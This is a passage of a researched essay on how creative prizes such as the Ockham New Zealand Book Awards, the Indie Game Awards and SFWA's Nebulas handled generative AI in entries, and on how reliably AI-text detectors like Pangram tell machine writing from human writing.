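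Rival film-makers who know more may hesitate to speak, because since 2025 the campaign regulations have penalised academy members, and people directly associated with an eligible film, for publicly disparaging "the techniques used in" any film. The ban protects films from smear campaigns like the one some supporters of *The Brutalist* thought they saw in the row over Brody's vowels. A neutral statement that a film used AI may not count as disparagement, but the published summary does not include that exception.

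Entrants cannot expect much guidance from individual decisions either. The film academy treats its rulings as final, and it gave no reason for excluding the score of *Behemoth!*. If it rejects a screenplay as insufficiently human without explaining why, other writers will not learn how much help from an LLM is too much. The academy could easily publish short, anonymous summaries of such rulings.

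## AI in part of a work: the Ockham book covers and the game Clair Obscur

A book prize or a game-of-the-year award usually goes to a whole work, so an organiser who objects to one AI-generated part has to decide whether the rest can still win. The film academy, by contrast, can reject a screenplay and still let the film's actors compete. In late 2025, New Zealand's main literary awards disqualified two works of fiction because of their covers, and the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes from Clair Obscur over temporary images that its makers had already replaced. Nobody disputed that people had written the books and made almost all of the game.

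### Two covers in New Zealand

The fiction prize at the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards is worth NZ$65,000, about US$37,000. The New Zealand Book Awards Trust, the charity that runs the awards, opened entries for 2026 on 7 August 2025. A new condition made books with AI-generated illustrations or AI-authored content ineligible, and judges assess a book as a whole, including its jacket design, according to RNZ's *Top writers ruled out of NZ book awards due to AI covers*. Entrants could still use AI for research, minor editorial help and formatting. The trust's announcement, *Submissions open for 2026 Ockham New Zealand Book Awards*, mentioned the new restrictions, and entrants had to declare that they had understood the conditions.

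Quentin Wilson Publishing, a small firm in Christchurch, entered Stephanie Johnson's short story collection *Obligate Carnivore* and *Angel Train*, four novellas by the former poet laureate Elizabeth Smither. One cover shows a cat with human teeth, and the other shows an angel flying above a train. A bookseller who suspected AI use alerted the trust, Wilson confirmed it, and the trust disqualified both books in November.

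The Spinoff's *How two AI book covers forced the publishing industry to reckon* (2025) gives the fullest account of who knew about the use of AI. Wilson had commissioned the covers from Sugarcube Studios, whose website had a page about its "AI-assisted" covers for his firm. He assumed the designers would use AI but did not tell the authors, and neither had contact with the designer. Johnson had suggested a "wicked-looking cat with fake teeth". She said she would have asked the studio not to use AI if she had known.

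Wilson objected mainly to the short notice. He told the Guardian, in a report that the Taipei Times (2025) reprinted, that the trust changed its rules in August, when publishers would already have designed the cover of every book entered. He said organisers normally announce such a change a year ahead. Sugarcube Studios called AI "a natural extension of our craft" and hoped awards would come to recognise digital design directed by people.

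Johnson feared that booksellers would refuse to stock her book and that readers would start to doubt the text too. Smither cared little about the prize, but told Wilson that the decision seemed to disrespect the designer, who had spent many hours on the angel.

Nicola Legat, who chairs the trust, answered that the criteria applied to everyone "regardless of their mana", a Māori word for prestige or standing. The trust said publishers had been given ample time to read the conditions. A few had asked about covers made with AI, but Wilson had not. He said he had believed his books complied.

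### The trust changes course

On 5 December the trust let both books back in. The New Zealand Book Awards Trust's *Book Awards Trust relaxes ruling on AI covers for 2026 awards* (2025) defends the rule but describes the harm to "two very fine authors" as collateral damage. Wilson had already told the trust that he had not fully engaged with the new rules and, when he entered the books, had not fully understood that AI had created the covers. This seems inconsistent with his earlier statement that he assumed the studio would use AI, but they could both be true if he thought of AI as an aid to the designers and did not realise that it had produced the pictures themselves.

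The announcement also disclosed that three other publishers had read the rules and told the awards administrator about their own AI covers. The trust now invited them to resubmit. Without that offer, publishers who had been open about using AI would have remained excluded while one who had said nothing got in. But extending the exception to them largely ended the ban on AI covers for the year, though the restriction on AI-authored text remained.

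Neither book was among the ten fiction titles in the New Zealand Book Awards Trust's *Ockham New Zealand Book Awards 2026 Longlist Announcement* (2026). Only 44 of the 178 entries across all four categories made the longlists, so the two books' absence is not evidence that the judges held the covers against them.

The trust had already taken a milder course with its children's book awards, which opened two weeks after the row began. The New Zealand Book Awards Trust's *Entries Open For 2026 NZCYA Awards* says the awards would exclude AI-authored text but postpone any decision on AI-generated illustrations until 2027, after the trust had consulted illustrators, designers and publishers, including the local branches of multinational companies. The odd result was that an AI-generated jacket could disqualify a book of short stories for adults, while the children's awards, which include a prize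 for illustration, had no rule against AI-generated pictures.

In August 2026 the trust announced an updated AI clause for the next Ockham awards, after consultation and research into what other countries do. The announcement again came on the day entries opened, when many of the year's books were already in the shops (New Zealand Book Awards Trust, *Submissions open for 2027 Ockham New Zealand Book Awards*, 2026), though publishers had less reason to be surprised this time.

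### The posters in *Clair Obscur*

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* is a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive. Soon after its release in April 2025, players posted screenshots of a pillar covered in posters whose pictures and lettering looked AI-generated. Sandfall removed the posters in an update and described them in its notes as a "placeholder", a temporary image used until the final art is ready.

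That summer François Meurisse, a co-founder of Sandfall, told the Spanish newspaper El País that the studio had used "some AI, but not much". PC Gamer reports that the newspaper later updated the article to state that the game contained nothing made with generative AI. Sandfall said, in comments quoted by GosuGamers, that some of the team briefly tried the first AI tools in 2022 to make temporary textures, and that its quality checks missed a few, which ended up in the released game. According to GamesBeat, Sandfall replaced them with its own work within five days.

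The Indie Game Awards, run by Six One Indie, exclude any game "developed using generative AI". When Sandfall entered *Clair Obscur*, a representative agreed that the studio had used none. The game won Game of the Year and Debut Game on 18 December 2025, and two days later the organisers withdrew both awards, The A.V. Club reports. They praised the game and acknowledged that Sandfall had removed the images, but said it had still broken their rules.

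In their first written statement, which Kotaku printed, the organisers said Sandfall had confirmed its use of AI art on the day of the ceremony, which sounds like a last-minute confession. *Indie Game Awards retracts Expedition 33 prizes due to generative AI* (Peters) includes a revised version, in which the organisers say that a "resurfaced interview" had come to their attention that day. The correction matters for the studio's reputation because Meurisse had spoken publicly about the AI months earlier. The organisers don't say in either version whether the representative knew about the 2022 experiments, so the statements establish that the declaration was wrong but not that anybody lied.

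By then voting had closed and Six One Indie had recorded the show, according to Insider Gaming's *Indie Game Awards Disqualifies Clair Obscur*. The screenshots and the interview had been public for months, so the organisers could have found them sooner.

The awards went to the runners-up, the puzzle game *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*. *Blue Prince* was suspected of AI use almost immediately. The Escapist apologised in its *Correction* for having suggested that the game's makers had used AI. The game's publisher, Raw Fury, says they used none.

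Other game awards treated *Clair Obscur* very differently. A week before the Indie Game Awards, it won nine prizes at The Game Awards, the industry's best-known ceremony (Crecente, 2025, *Clair Obscur takes home 9 Game Awards including Game of the Year*). In February 2026 it won five more at the D.I.C.E. Awards of the Academy of Interactive Arts and Sciences, again including Game of the Year, as well as a prize for art direction (Crecente, 2026, *Clair Obscur*). The withdrawal was well known by then, so the D.I.C.E. result suggests that industry professionals did not think a few discarded posters spoiled the game's art.

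The current rules of the BAFTA Games Awards, the British film and television academy's prizes for games, cover games released from November 2025 onwards, so they never applied to *Clair Obscur*. They would, however, treat the two complaints against Sandfall differently. BAFTA says the awards honour human achievement in "the final artistic outcome", and the organisers may ask for evidence of human creativity. Textures that the studio had replaced would matter little under that standard. But BAFTA can also revoke an award if the entrant supplied false information, and that rule might cover Sandfall's declaration.

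### Notice and responsibility

Both rules applied to work that people had done before they had to answer for it. Sandfall made its placeholders in 2022, and its representative gave the answer years later. Wilson said the covers were finished before August 2025.

His argument is strongest for books published early that year, before the rule existed. It is weaker for his own two, which Literary Hub says appeared in November. There was probably time to replace their covers in August, though a small publisher may not have had the money. He could also have asked the trust or declared the use of AI, as three other publishers did.

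Sandfall had better notice than the book publishers in one respect, because it had to answer a direct question about AI. The trust relied on a general declaration that the entrant had understood the conditions, and expected publishers to check with their designers. A question on the entry form about the cover, separate from the text, might have prompted Wilson to call the design studio.

Sandfall lost prizes through its own mistakes. It made the images, overlooked them before release and gave the wrong answer. Johnson and Smither, by contrast, were out of the running for NZ$65,000 because of a decision by their publisher and a studio they had never dealt with, until the trust relented in December. Wilson, who had signed the entry, stood to lose far less because the prize would have gone to an author.

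As a remedy, the New Zealand Society of Authors proposed a model contract clause requiring publishers to get an author's written consent before using generative AI for work such as a cover, a translation or an audiobook narration. Publishers commonly require authors to promise that AI did not write the text, but authors seldom ask for a promise in return. The clause would have given Johnson the chance to refuse, though an author could still lose the prize if the publisher broke it.

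### How much a part matters

The size of the AI-generated part is a poor measure of its importance. A cover is one picture on a book of perhaps 200 pages, and the posters were a few images in a game that takes dozens of hours to play. But the cover is the first thing a buyer sees, while a player could finish *Clair Obscur* without noticing the posters.

It is more useful to ask whether the part was present when the jury judged the work, and whether the prize was meant to judge that part. The covers were still on the books. Johnson, who had judged the awards in 2023, told the awards manager that she had ignored covers then, and the manager said she should have considered them. She checked the guidelines and found that they did include jacket design, The Independent reports. So the trust was entitled to consider the covers, although in a fiction prize they must have counted for very little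 compared with the writing.

The textures had been gone for about eight months when *Clair Obscur* won. They mattered only because the Indie Game Awards' rule covers how a studio develops a game, not what the game contains. The Ockham rule mostly covers what is in the finished book, which is why the trust could allow AI for research. A similar rule would have let the corrected version of *Clair Obscur* compete. A ban on AI anywhere in development would have disqualified any book whose author had asked ChatGPT a factual question, as well as the books with Wilson's covers.

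Windows Central warned that such a broad rule could leave few games eligible as studios adopt AI tools for everyday work, and could encourage studios not to disclose their use. The second risk seems more immediate, because a studio that tried an image generator for a few days three years earlier has little to gain by mentioning it and could be disqualified if it does.

Both organisers could have imposed lighter sanctions. The trust could have told its judges to ignore the two covers, or required only disclosure in 2026 and enforced the ban a year later. Its approach to children's illustrations shows that it could have waited. The Indie Game Awards could have published a correction and a reprimand, or excluded the game from any prize for art. Letting Sandfall keep everything would have been harder to defend, because the rule was clear and other studios may have answered truthfully and so stayed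 out of the contest.

### The case for a rule without exceptions

The best argument for both organisers is that illustrators and designers are makers too. A literary prize that protects novelists from AI but lets publishers replace the cover artist treats covers as packaging rather than creative work worth protecting. Booksellers Aotearoa New Zealand, the trade association for bookshops, made this case well in its letter to the trust. Rowland (2025), in *Letter of support for the NZ Book Awards Trust regarding AI use*, describes a cover as "a creative interpretation of the story within" and the work of people with judgement and cultural understanding. The association has ties to the awards, since its BookHub service sponsors them and the trust listed Renée Rowland among its own members in January 2026, but the argument doesn't depend on those ties.

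Visual artists have an even stronger claim in a game, because players look at their work throughout. By Sandfall's account, however, the AI textures on the posters were a few forgotten placeholders, which the studio replaced with its own textures, so AI did not take the place of an artist's finished work. The argument is therefore weaker against these placeholders than against a published cover.

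Organisers also have a practical reason to refuse exceptions. If one entrant can plead that the AI-generated part was small, or that somebody else was responsible, every later entrant can do the same, and the organiser must investigate each claim. The trust, for example, made an exception for two sympathetic authors and then had to include three more publishers to be fair, after which the rule on covers had little effect.

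This is a good reason not to grant exceptions after the deadline, but it doesn't mean the rule must cover every part of a work. The Ockham rule already distinguished between writing a text with AI and using AI to format it. A prize could have an equally clear rule that bans AI-generated text and leaves covers to the Publishers Association's book design awards, where a jury compares designers' work and the designer is the entrant who stands to lose. The drawback, which the trust had good reason to dislike, is that a publisher could then win a major fiction prize with a book whose cover no illustrator had been paid to draw.

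## The Nebula Awards, December 2025: from disclosure to a ban

The Nebula Awards, which honour science fiction and fantasy, went from a disclosure rule to a ban in one day, 19 December 2025. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), a professional body based in the United States, has given the awards since 1965. Its members nominate the works and vote for the winners, so SFWA had expected the people who objected to the disclosure rule to apply it.

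### One rule, two versions

The board approved the first version on 29 October by eight votes to none, with one member absent, according to SFWA's *Board Votes and Official Announcements* (2026). SFWA attached an out-of-date file to its record of the vote and did not replace it until 23 December, so members who relied on that page would have missed the new text. Nominations opened on 1 December under SFWA's *Revised Nebula Award Balloting Timeline* (2025).

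SFWA's president, Kate Ristau, explained the rules to members on the morning of 19 December in *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (SFWA, 2025). She began with poetry, a new category that year. After a long discussion of how to tell a poem from very short prose, the committees had settled on "poem of any length" and left the rest to the members. The vice president, Anthony Eichenlaub, summed up the approach as "Trust the voters." SFWA planned to do the same with LLMs by asking finalists about their use before the ballot came out and letting members decide whether to vote for those works.

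Voters can judge from the page whether a text is a poem, but they would have had to trust the finalists' own reports of LLM use, so the two cases are less alike than SFWA supposed.

Complaints came in at once. Sanford (2025) reports in *sfwa changes nebula award rules* that SFWA gave in to them after a few hours. In *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards*, Ristau (2025) told members that the board had held two votes that day and changed both clauses.

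| | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by LLMs | Ineligible if "wholly written using generative large language model (LLM) tools" | Ineligible if "written, either wholly or partially, by generative large language model (LLM) tools" |
| Other use of LLMs | Works that used LLMs "at any point during the writing process" must disclose this on accepting the nomination, and SFWA will explain the use to voters on the final ballot | Works that used LLMs "at any point during the writing process" must disclose this on accepting the nomination, "and those works will be disqualified" |

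The first version of the rules excluded very little. It would have barred a wholly AI-generated story such as *The Land of Machine Memories*, but *Erinnerung*, which contained rewritten ChatGPT material, could have reached the ballot with a note disclosing the use of AI.

The change to the first clause passed 7 to 0, with two members absent, and the change to the second passed 9 to 0. All eight people who had approved the disclosure rule in October voted to replace it. They may have given it little thought then, when it was part of a package that also covered poetry, comics and appeals.

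Ristau wrote that the earlier text had not reflected SFWA's policy or its "deeply held beliefs and values". On 22 December the board apologised to members. It said it had wanted to inform voters about the many ways LLMs now enter the writing process, but that "our approach and wording was wrong". It also opened a survey on LLM use.

### Why members wanted a ban

Many members objected to how AI companies had built their models. SFWA had already complained in its *Current Statement on AI/ML Use* (2023) that popular products contained large amounts of creative work "without regard to the rights of the authors and artists" who made it. Ristau put it more strongly in January, saying in *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026) that writers' work was being "stolen, plagiarized, and degraded". On this view, a writer who uses an LLM profits from colleagues whom AI companies did not pay, whether or not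 the writer discloses it, and the first version of the rule invited those same colleagues to give that writer a prize.

Members also feared that a disclosure note on the ballot would normalize AI use by presenting it as one more fact about a book, like its publisher. According to Gizmodo's *nebula awards yelled at until they completely ban use of ai*, the disclosure clause set off the controversy. Some readers also objected. In *Answering the SFWA’s Survey on LLM Use in Industry*, Hans wrote that it would be very disappointing to see the Nebulas accept generative AI, and asked for severe consequences for entrants who hid their use of it.

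Others worried about the award's reputation, and the board admitted in its apology that its actions had overshadowed the writers and works the Nebulas depend on.

The fear that disclosure would make AI use seem normal is the least certain of these arguments. If voters were as hostile to AI as the protest suggested, they would probably have rejected most works with a disclosure note, and the note might have shamed finalists more than it made the practice respectable. The argument about training is stronger because it does not depend on the vote. It also supports a much wider ban than one on generated prose, and SFWA's difficulties began with that wider scope.

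### What "at any point" can catch

LLMs are now built into programs that writers were using long before 2022. Bernoff's *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards* cites Google Search, Microsoft Word and the grammar checker Grammarly. A novelist who looks up the weight of a medieval sword may find an LLM-generated summary above the search results. If the novelist uses the weight it gives in a chapter, an LLM has played a part "during the writing process", even though the novelist never asked for one.

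The writer Erin Underwood made this case in an open letter to SFWA. She accepted that creation must remain in human hands but argued that a yes-or-no rule could not work, and that writers should not suffer for "incidental, accidental, or third-party use" by the businesses around them. The novelist Chuck Wendig, a firm opponent of AI, mocked most of the letter in *my open letter to that open letter about ai in writing* (terribleminds, 2025). But he called its point about accidental use one of its only reasonable parts, because technology companies were forcing AI features on people.

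Enforcement was the other worry. Friedman (2025), in *nebula awards prohibit llm use at any point during the writing process*, expected disappointed readers to start accusing nominees and winners. Sanford, who had reported the members' anger, warned against a witch hunt in which people go after writers by "dissecting their every story" for the slightest trace of an LLM.

The timing made things worse for writers who had used AI by accident. The ban applied to works published in 2025, so they had finished writing before anyone told them that a search summary might matter. They couldn't go back and write the book again without the software, whereas a publisher can replace an unsuitable cover. Under SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules*, the board must make every attempt to avoid changing the rules during nominations, unless a change is unavoidable. It amended the AI clauses on the nineteenth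 day of nominations.

The amended second clause is also odd because the board kept the old duty to disclose and added a penalty for what is disclosed. A finalist who used an LLM loses the nomination by admitting it, but very likely keeps it by staying silent.

### The guidance of February 2026

SFWA set up a working group on AI, and on 12 February the board backed releasing the group's draft guidance while recognising that it needed more work, according to the board's minutes (SFWA, 2026). The survey had drawn 1,930 responses by 9 February. Because it was open to the public, and SFWA says its scientific accuracy matters less than the information it collects, the results cannot be used to estimate what share of members support the ban.

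SFWA's guidance in *Advocacy Corner* (2026) gives examples of permitted and forbidden uses. A work is ineligible if generative AI created any draft language or if the writer pasted in text from an AI system. "Automated transformation" of the writer's own words also makes a work ineligible, such as asking an LLM to make a passage more aggressive or to rewrite it for consistency. Spellcheck, rule-based editing tools and database searches are generally acceptable, as are accessibility tools that do none of the forbidden things.

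Under this guidance, using a spellchecker won't disqualify a work. Grammar checkers are harder to judge because the guidance depends on how the program works. A rule-based checker follows instructions that a programmer wrote, such as flagging a word typed twice, while one built on an LLM predicts and suggests a likelier wording. Both may underline the same sentence in the same colour, and a software update can replace one kind with the other. SFWA's Emerging Tech Committee is therefore compiling a list of common programs that explains how far each relies on LLMs and how to switch off the AI features. In SFWA's *Emerging Tech Resources*, the committee says that writers are "scrambling to figure out where AI has been inserted into common software".

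It remains unclear whether the ban covers using AI for ideas and research. Ruei-Jie Chang got the idea for *Stargazers* from ChatGPT, which falls under "at any point during the writing process" if finding an idea is part of writing. But all the disqualifying examples in the guidance concern language, and neither list mentions brainstorming with a chatbot, although the survey had asked about it. Chang's use of Claude to translate the draft probably counts as automated transformation.

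The guidance also mentions that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tolerates "de minimis" AI use when it certifies books as human-authored. The Grammy rule contains the same phrase. SFWA's rule has no such allowance, so one generated sentence makes a novel ineligible.

SFWA admits that nobody can determine perfectly whether an LLM helped to write a work, and says it supports authors' good-faith statements. In 2023 it likewise noted that the field had no accepted definitions of AI-written and AI-assisted work, and urged people to forgive honest mistakes (SFWA). The awards commissioner decides doubtful cases. A writer can appeal to a three-person rules committee and then to the board, which votes if two of its members think the appeal is justified. Few of the prizes described so far offer an accused entrant a comparable process.

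### The first awards under the ban

SFWA announced the finalists on 15 March 2026. It had planned to ask all 57 about LLMs before they appeared on the ballot, but SFWA's *Nebula Awards Finalists Announced* (2026) marked seven with an asterisk because SFWA was still waiting for them to accept the nomination and answer the question. The seven were the game *Hollow Knight: Silksong* and all six finalists for the Ray Bradbury award, which goes to films and television. File 770's *Pixel Scroll 3/16/26 O Dostaks Come And Stalk With Us* (2026) reported that the site had asked SFWA whether these finalists had a deadline and would be replaced if they missed it.

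When SFWA named the winners on 6 June, six works still had a footnote saying that SFWA had received no statement on LLM use during the final ballot (SFWA (2026)). Only the television series *Murderbot* had lost its footnote, and it won the Bradbury award. SFWA's members may simply have liked it best, since it is based on Martha Wells's books, the first of which won a Nebula, so the win doesn't show that they rewarded it for answering.

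The missing statements are not evidence that anybody used an LLM, since all six works came from large studios or a game developer, where a letter from a writers' association may never have reached the right person. They do show that SFWA had no way to handle finalists who didn't reply. Removing them all would have left one title on the Bradbury ballot unless SFWA added replacements. Keeping them let film studios ignore a question that every finalist for the prose awards had answered.

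*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, which had lost two Indie Game Awards over AI-generated textures, was a finalist for game writing without an asterisk. File 770 relayed a question from the podcaster Liz Batty about how it had qualified. The game went on to win. The result is consistent with the wording of the rule, which covers works written by LLMs. The textures were images, and the award was for the script.

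The same wording leaves a gap in the rules for the comics award, which SFWA gave for the first time that night. Image generators are not LLMs, so a comic with a human script and AI-generated drawings would break neither clause, though it would hardly meet the guidance's broader demand for "human-created" work. SFWA will rename the category Comics Writing next year, which makes it clearer that the award is for the script but also makes the drawings easier to overlook.

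### The Comic-Con art show

San Diego Comic-Con, a large American comics and popular culture convention, similarly reversed its policy on AI art in January 2026. Its art show is an exhibition and sale, so admission matters more than any award. Under the old rule, artists could show AI-generated pieces if they labelled them and did not sell them. They also had to say in the description if they had asked the program to imitate somebody's style. After artists protested, the organisers barred all material made wholly or partly by AI, 404 Media reported.

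The old Comic-Con rule was stricter than SFWA's first version because it barred AI-generated pictures from sale and also addressed the copying of styles. Artists still rejected it. Like the novelists, they thought a label did not make up for the way companies had trained the models. They also objected that generated pictures took wall space that people's work could have had.

The new rule has the same weakness as the Nebula ban, because "partly" could cover a painting with one corner extended by Photoshop's Generative Fill. The art show coordinator alone decides doubtful cases, which is quick but leaves artists without an appeal like the one SFWA offers.

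### Defining "use"

Two of the answers offered in SFWA's survey show why the word is so hard to define. One was that any AI use outside the writing itself is fine, because only the words on the page matter. The other was that writers cannot ethically use the technology at all, because its makers relied on piracy and it harms the environment and marginalised people. The first view requires a definition based on the text, while the second requires one that covers conduct. The two clauses of the Nebula rule roughly correspond to these views, but SFWA has mostly explained the first clause.

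A definition based on the text could make a work ineligible if anyone used generative AI to write, reword or translate a passage in the published version. Writers would not have to find out how their grammar checker works, because the rule would depend on what the program did. It would still need an exception for spelling, punctuation and single grammatical corrections. An organiser could instead list permitted tools, as the Caine Prize for African short stories does, but such a list goes out of date whenever a company adds an AI feature to a listed program.

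The word "anyone" makes that sentence hard to apply. If a copy editor runs a chapter through a chatbot without telling the author, the published text contains an LLM's wording even though the author has done nothing wrong. Underwood would let the book stay. But an exception for authors who did not know would reward those who deliberately avoided asking. A fairer version would require authors to ask their editors and publishers, and would protect those who were given a false answer.

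A definition of AI use based on the writer's conduct has to account for AI-generated search summaries. The simplest way is to count only deliberate use, where the writer chose to put a question or a passage to an AI system. A novelist who glanced at a search summary would then remain eligible, while one who asked a chatbot for a plot would not. This would respect the members' objection to the models without punishing writers for their software's default settings. But the rule would be almost impossible to check, since a conversation about a plot may leave no trace in the book.

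Either definition would also need a starting date that gives writers time to follow it, and a deadline for finalists to answer or be removed from the ballot.

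## Telling machine writing from human writing: what detectors and readers can do

A prize that bans AI-generated text can run entries through an AI detector or rely on its jury to notice it. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award, then came the AI* (2026) recounts how critics cited the detector Pangram against the winners of the Commonwealth and Caine prizes in 2026, and how both organisers investigated and cleared them. In tests, Pangram now makes very few mistakes, while people who seldom use chatbots make many. But the tests have mostly used kinds of writing other than the stories that win those prizes.

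### How a detector learns

Because LLMs tend to choose probable words, early detectors measured how predictable a text was, usually by its perplexity, which is low for predictable text. This method can mistake plain human writing for machine writing. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that it also fails on the Declaration of Independence, which is in LLMs' training data.

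Pangram is a classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. Emi and Spero, who work for the company, built an early version in four steps:

1. They collected about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were common. Most were reviews and books, and 300,000 were pieces of creative writing.
2. They had LLMs write a counterpart, which they call a mirror, for each human text in the training set. For a student essay, the LLM first proposed a title and then wrote an essay of similar length under it. Because the two texts share a subject, the classifier has to learn from differences in wording and style.
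3. They trained the classifier on both sets.
4. They ran it on more of the human documents, picked out some that it wrongly flagged, generated mirrors of those, and trained it again with the additions.

The company repeats the last step for as long as it helps. By the company's figures, the fourth step cut the false-positive rate for creative writing, which is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags as machine-written, from 1.51 per cent to 0.02 per cent. The company measured this rate on documents kept out of training but drawn from the same collection, so the figure is weaker evidence about kinds of writing that the collection lacks.

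Pangram divides a long text into passages, called windows, and gives each one a score and a label. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes how researchers turned these labels into a percentage for a whole book by dividing the number of windows with any label other than "human written" by the total. If a story has ten windows and the program flags nine, the result is 90 per cent, which is the share of windows flagged and not the probability that a machine wrote the story.

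### What a score measures

A plagiarism checker can show the text that a writer copied, so anyone can compare the two. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) explains that an AI detector has no such source to show, so nobody can check its result in the same way. Its score only estimates, statistically, whether the wording is more like the machine-written or the human-written examples it was trained on.

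*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes informal, unsystematic trials in which identical sentences received different labels when the text around them changed. This could be expected from a program that scores whole windows of text, but it is still a good reason not to treat one highlighted sentence as proof that a machine wrote it.

The labels also fit prize rules badly. Pangram labels a work "AI-assisted" only once the amount of AI editing passes a threshold, whereas a single generated sentence makes a work ineligible under the Nebula rule. A story could therefore be labeled "human" and still break the rule. A flag would also be hard to interpret if a writer had drafted the story in one language and had an AI system translate it, because the detector isn't meant for AI translations, according to the company's documentation.

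Pangram judges only a text's prose, but general-purpose LLMs may also be able to tell where its ideas came from. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked 72 models who had the ideas in a text and who wrote the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas in 97 per cent of cases, averaged over the four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose in a sample of 860 texts. Other leading models did worse on stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Gemini 4 Argon recognised the ideas as a machine's in only 30 per cent of these stories. A novelist who took one plot twist from a chatbot would presumably be harder to identify than someone who worked from a full set of machine ideas.

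The same researchers asked models to name the human author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 per cent of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by authors it rated as unknown. This ability could undermine anonymous judging for well-known writers, but it can't help newcomers prove that their stories are their own.

### Measured error rates

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English-language exam. The detectors labelled a large proportion of the essays as AI-generated but rarely misclassified texts by native speakers, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). At least one of the seven flagged almost every TOEFL essay. The detectors probably made these errors because people writing in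 a second language use more predictable words, which gives their essays low perplexity.

Liang tested only 91 TOEFL essays, and the detectors used are now out of date. Emi and Spero reported that Pangram flagged none of those essays, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and about five (0.09 per cent) of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. Liang's result is therefore poor evidence against Pangram, but it is still a good reason to ask how any detector performs on the people it will be used to judge.

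*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the first large independent comparison of current commercial detectors to include Pangram. Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, had four LLMs write a matching version of each, and ran all the passages through four detectors. Pangram flagged none of the 1,000 human excerpts from novels and missed none of the generated ones. Its false-positive rate was highest, at 0.75 per cent, on restaurant reviews, which are much shorter.

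The test made all four programs look slightly better than they are. For each kind of text, Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off score that best separated human from machine passages in the same collection they were testing. An organiser cannot do this with entries whose origin is unknown. The novels came from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, and few prize entries resemble Victorian fiction.

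In mid-2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai at their default settings on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-generated. Originality.ai flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages, or 10 per cent. In a much larger set, Desai and colleagues found that Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English and caught 97 per cent of fully AI-generated ones. Bradley Emi, a co-author of the paper, works for Pangram, so this test wasn't independent. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose LLM, also caught 97 per cent and flagged one human text.

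Two other studies used non-fiction. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports one false positive among 5,000 scientific abstracts, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports two among 20,100 older web pages.

The true rate may be above zero even when the measured rate is zero. The last column gives the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the highest true rate that remains plausible after such a result.

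| Test | Human-written texts | Flagged by Pangram | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,000 excerpts from old novels | 0 | 0.4% |
| Epoch AI | 165 fiction passages | 0 | 2.2% |
| *Large Language Model Turnover* | 5,000 scientific abstracts | 1 | 0.1% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English texts of many kinds | 0 | 0.04% |
| *The uneven rise* | 20,100 web pages | 2 | 0.04% |

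The test with the most relevant texts is thus also the least precise. Its evidence is also weaker than the number of passages suggests, because Epoch AI took five from each writer. If a few writers have a style that triggers false alarms, the number of writers matters more than the number of passages, and there were only 33 writers in fiction. Even if one writer in ten had such a style, a test of 33 writers could plausibly produce no false alarms.

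*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Neither detector labelled many of them "AI", but Pangram's false-positive rate rose sharply when the researchers also counted "mixed" as evidence of AI use. An organiser who treats "mixed" as a finding of cheating is relying on a much less reliable result than the one in the table.

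An organiser who uses a weaker detector risks wrongly accusing human writers. The open-source program in Jabarian and Imas's comparison flagged 53 per cent of the human-written novel excerpts as AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that Pangram and GPTZero disagreed about 118 of 1,000 articles. Pangram labelled 108 of those as AI, while GPTZero labelled them as human. This doesn't show which program was right, but an accused writer could find a favourable second opinion fairly easily.

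All detectors also miss some machine-written text, and they miss a great deal of certain kinds. Neither a "human" label nor an "AI" label is therefore enough to prove whether an entrant used AI.

### Eight poems in Singapore

The Singapore poetry competition that recalled its eight winners in 2024 ran into most of these problems. The organiser, Migrant Writers of Singapore, called for poems about empathy on 2 September and had withdrawn the results by 23 September. The New Paper's *3 submissions to poetry competition were AI-generated* (2024) reports that participants and volunteers raised the alarm. After detector checks, the organiser attributed three of the winning poems and a sizeable number of the other entries to AI.

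The entrants were migrants writing in English, many probably in a second or third language. Poems are also often short, and most detectors are unreliable below a recommended minimum length. The organiser's spokeswoman accepted that some entrants might have used translation, grammar or spelling tools, and that the detectors might have mistaken the result for AI-generated text. She promised to treat each case sensitively and to speak to the people concerned, but the organiser had already announced its conclusion about the three entries.

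A poem written in Bengali or Tagalog and translated by software is a harder case. The guidelines asked for original works in English. The spokeswoman said that future contests would state explicitly that AI-generated writing was unacceptable, which suggests that these guidelines had not. An entrant could reasonably have thought that a translated poem was original.

The organiser did well to withdraw the results quickly, and the three judges agreed to judge again. But it would have been fairer to ask the eight winners for drafts, including any in their own languages, before saying publicly how many had used AI.

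### What a flag means among thousands of entries

Suppose a prize receives 7,806 entries, the number The Independent reports for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. If machines wrote 5 per cent of them and a detector catches 95 per cent of those, it flags 371 of about 390 machine-written stories. The number of the 7,416 human-written stories it wrongly flags depends on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Human stories flagged | All stories flagged | Share of flagged stories that are machine-written |
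|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 378 | 98% |
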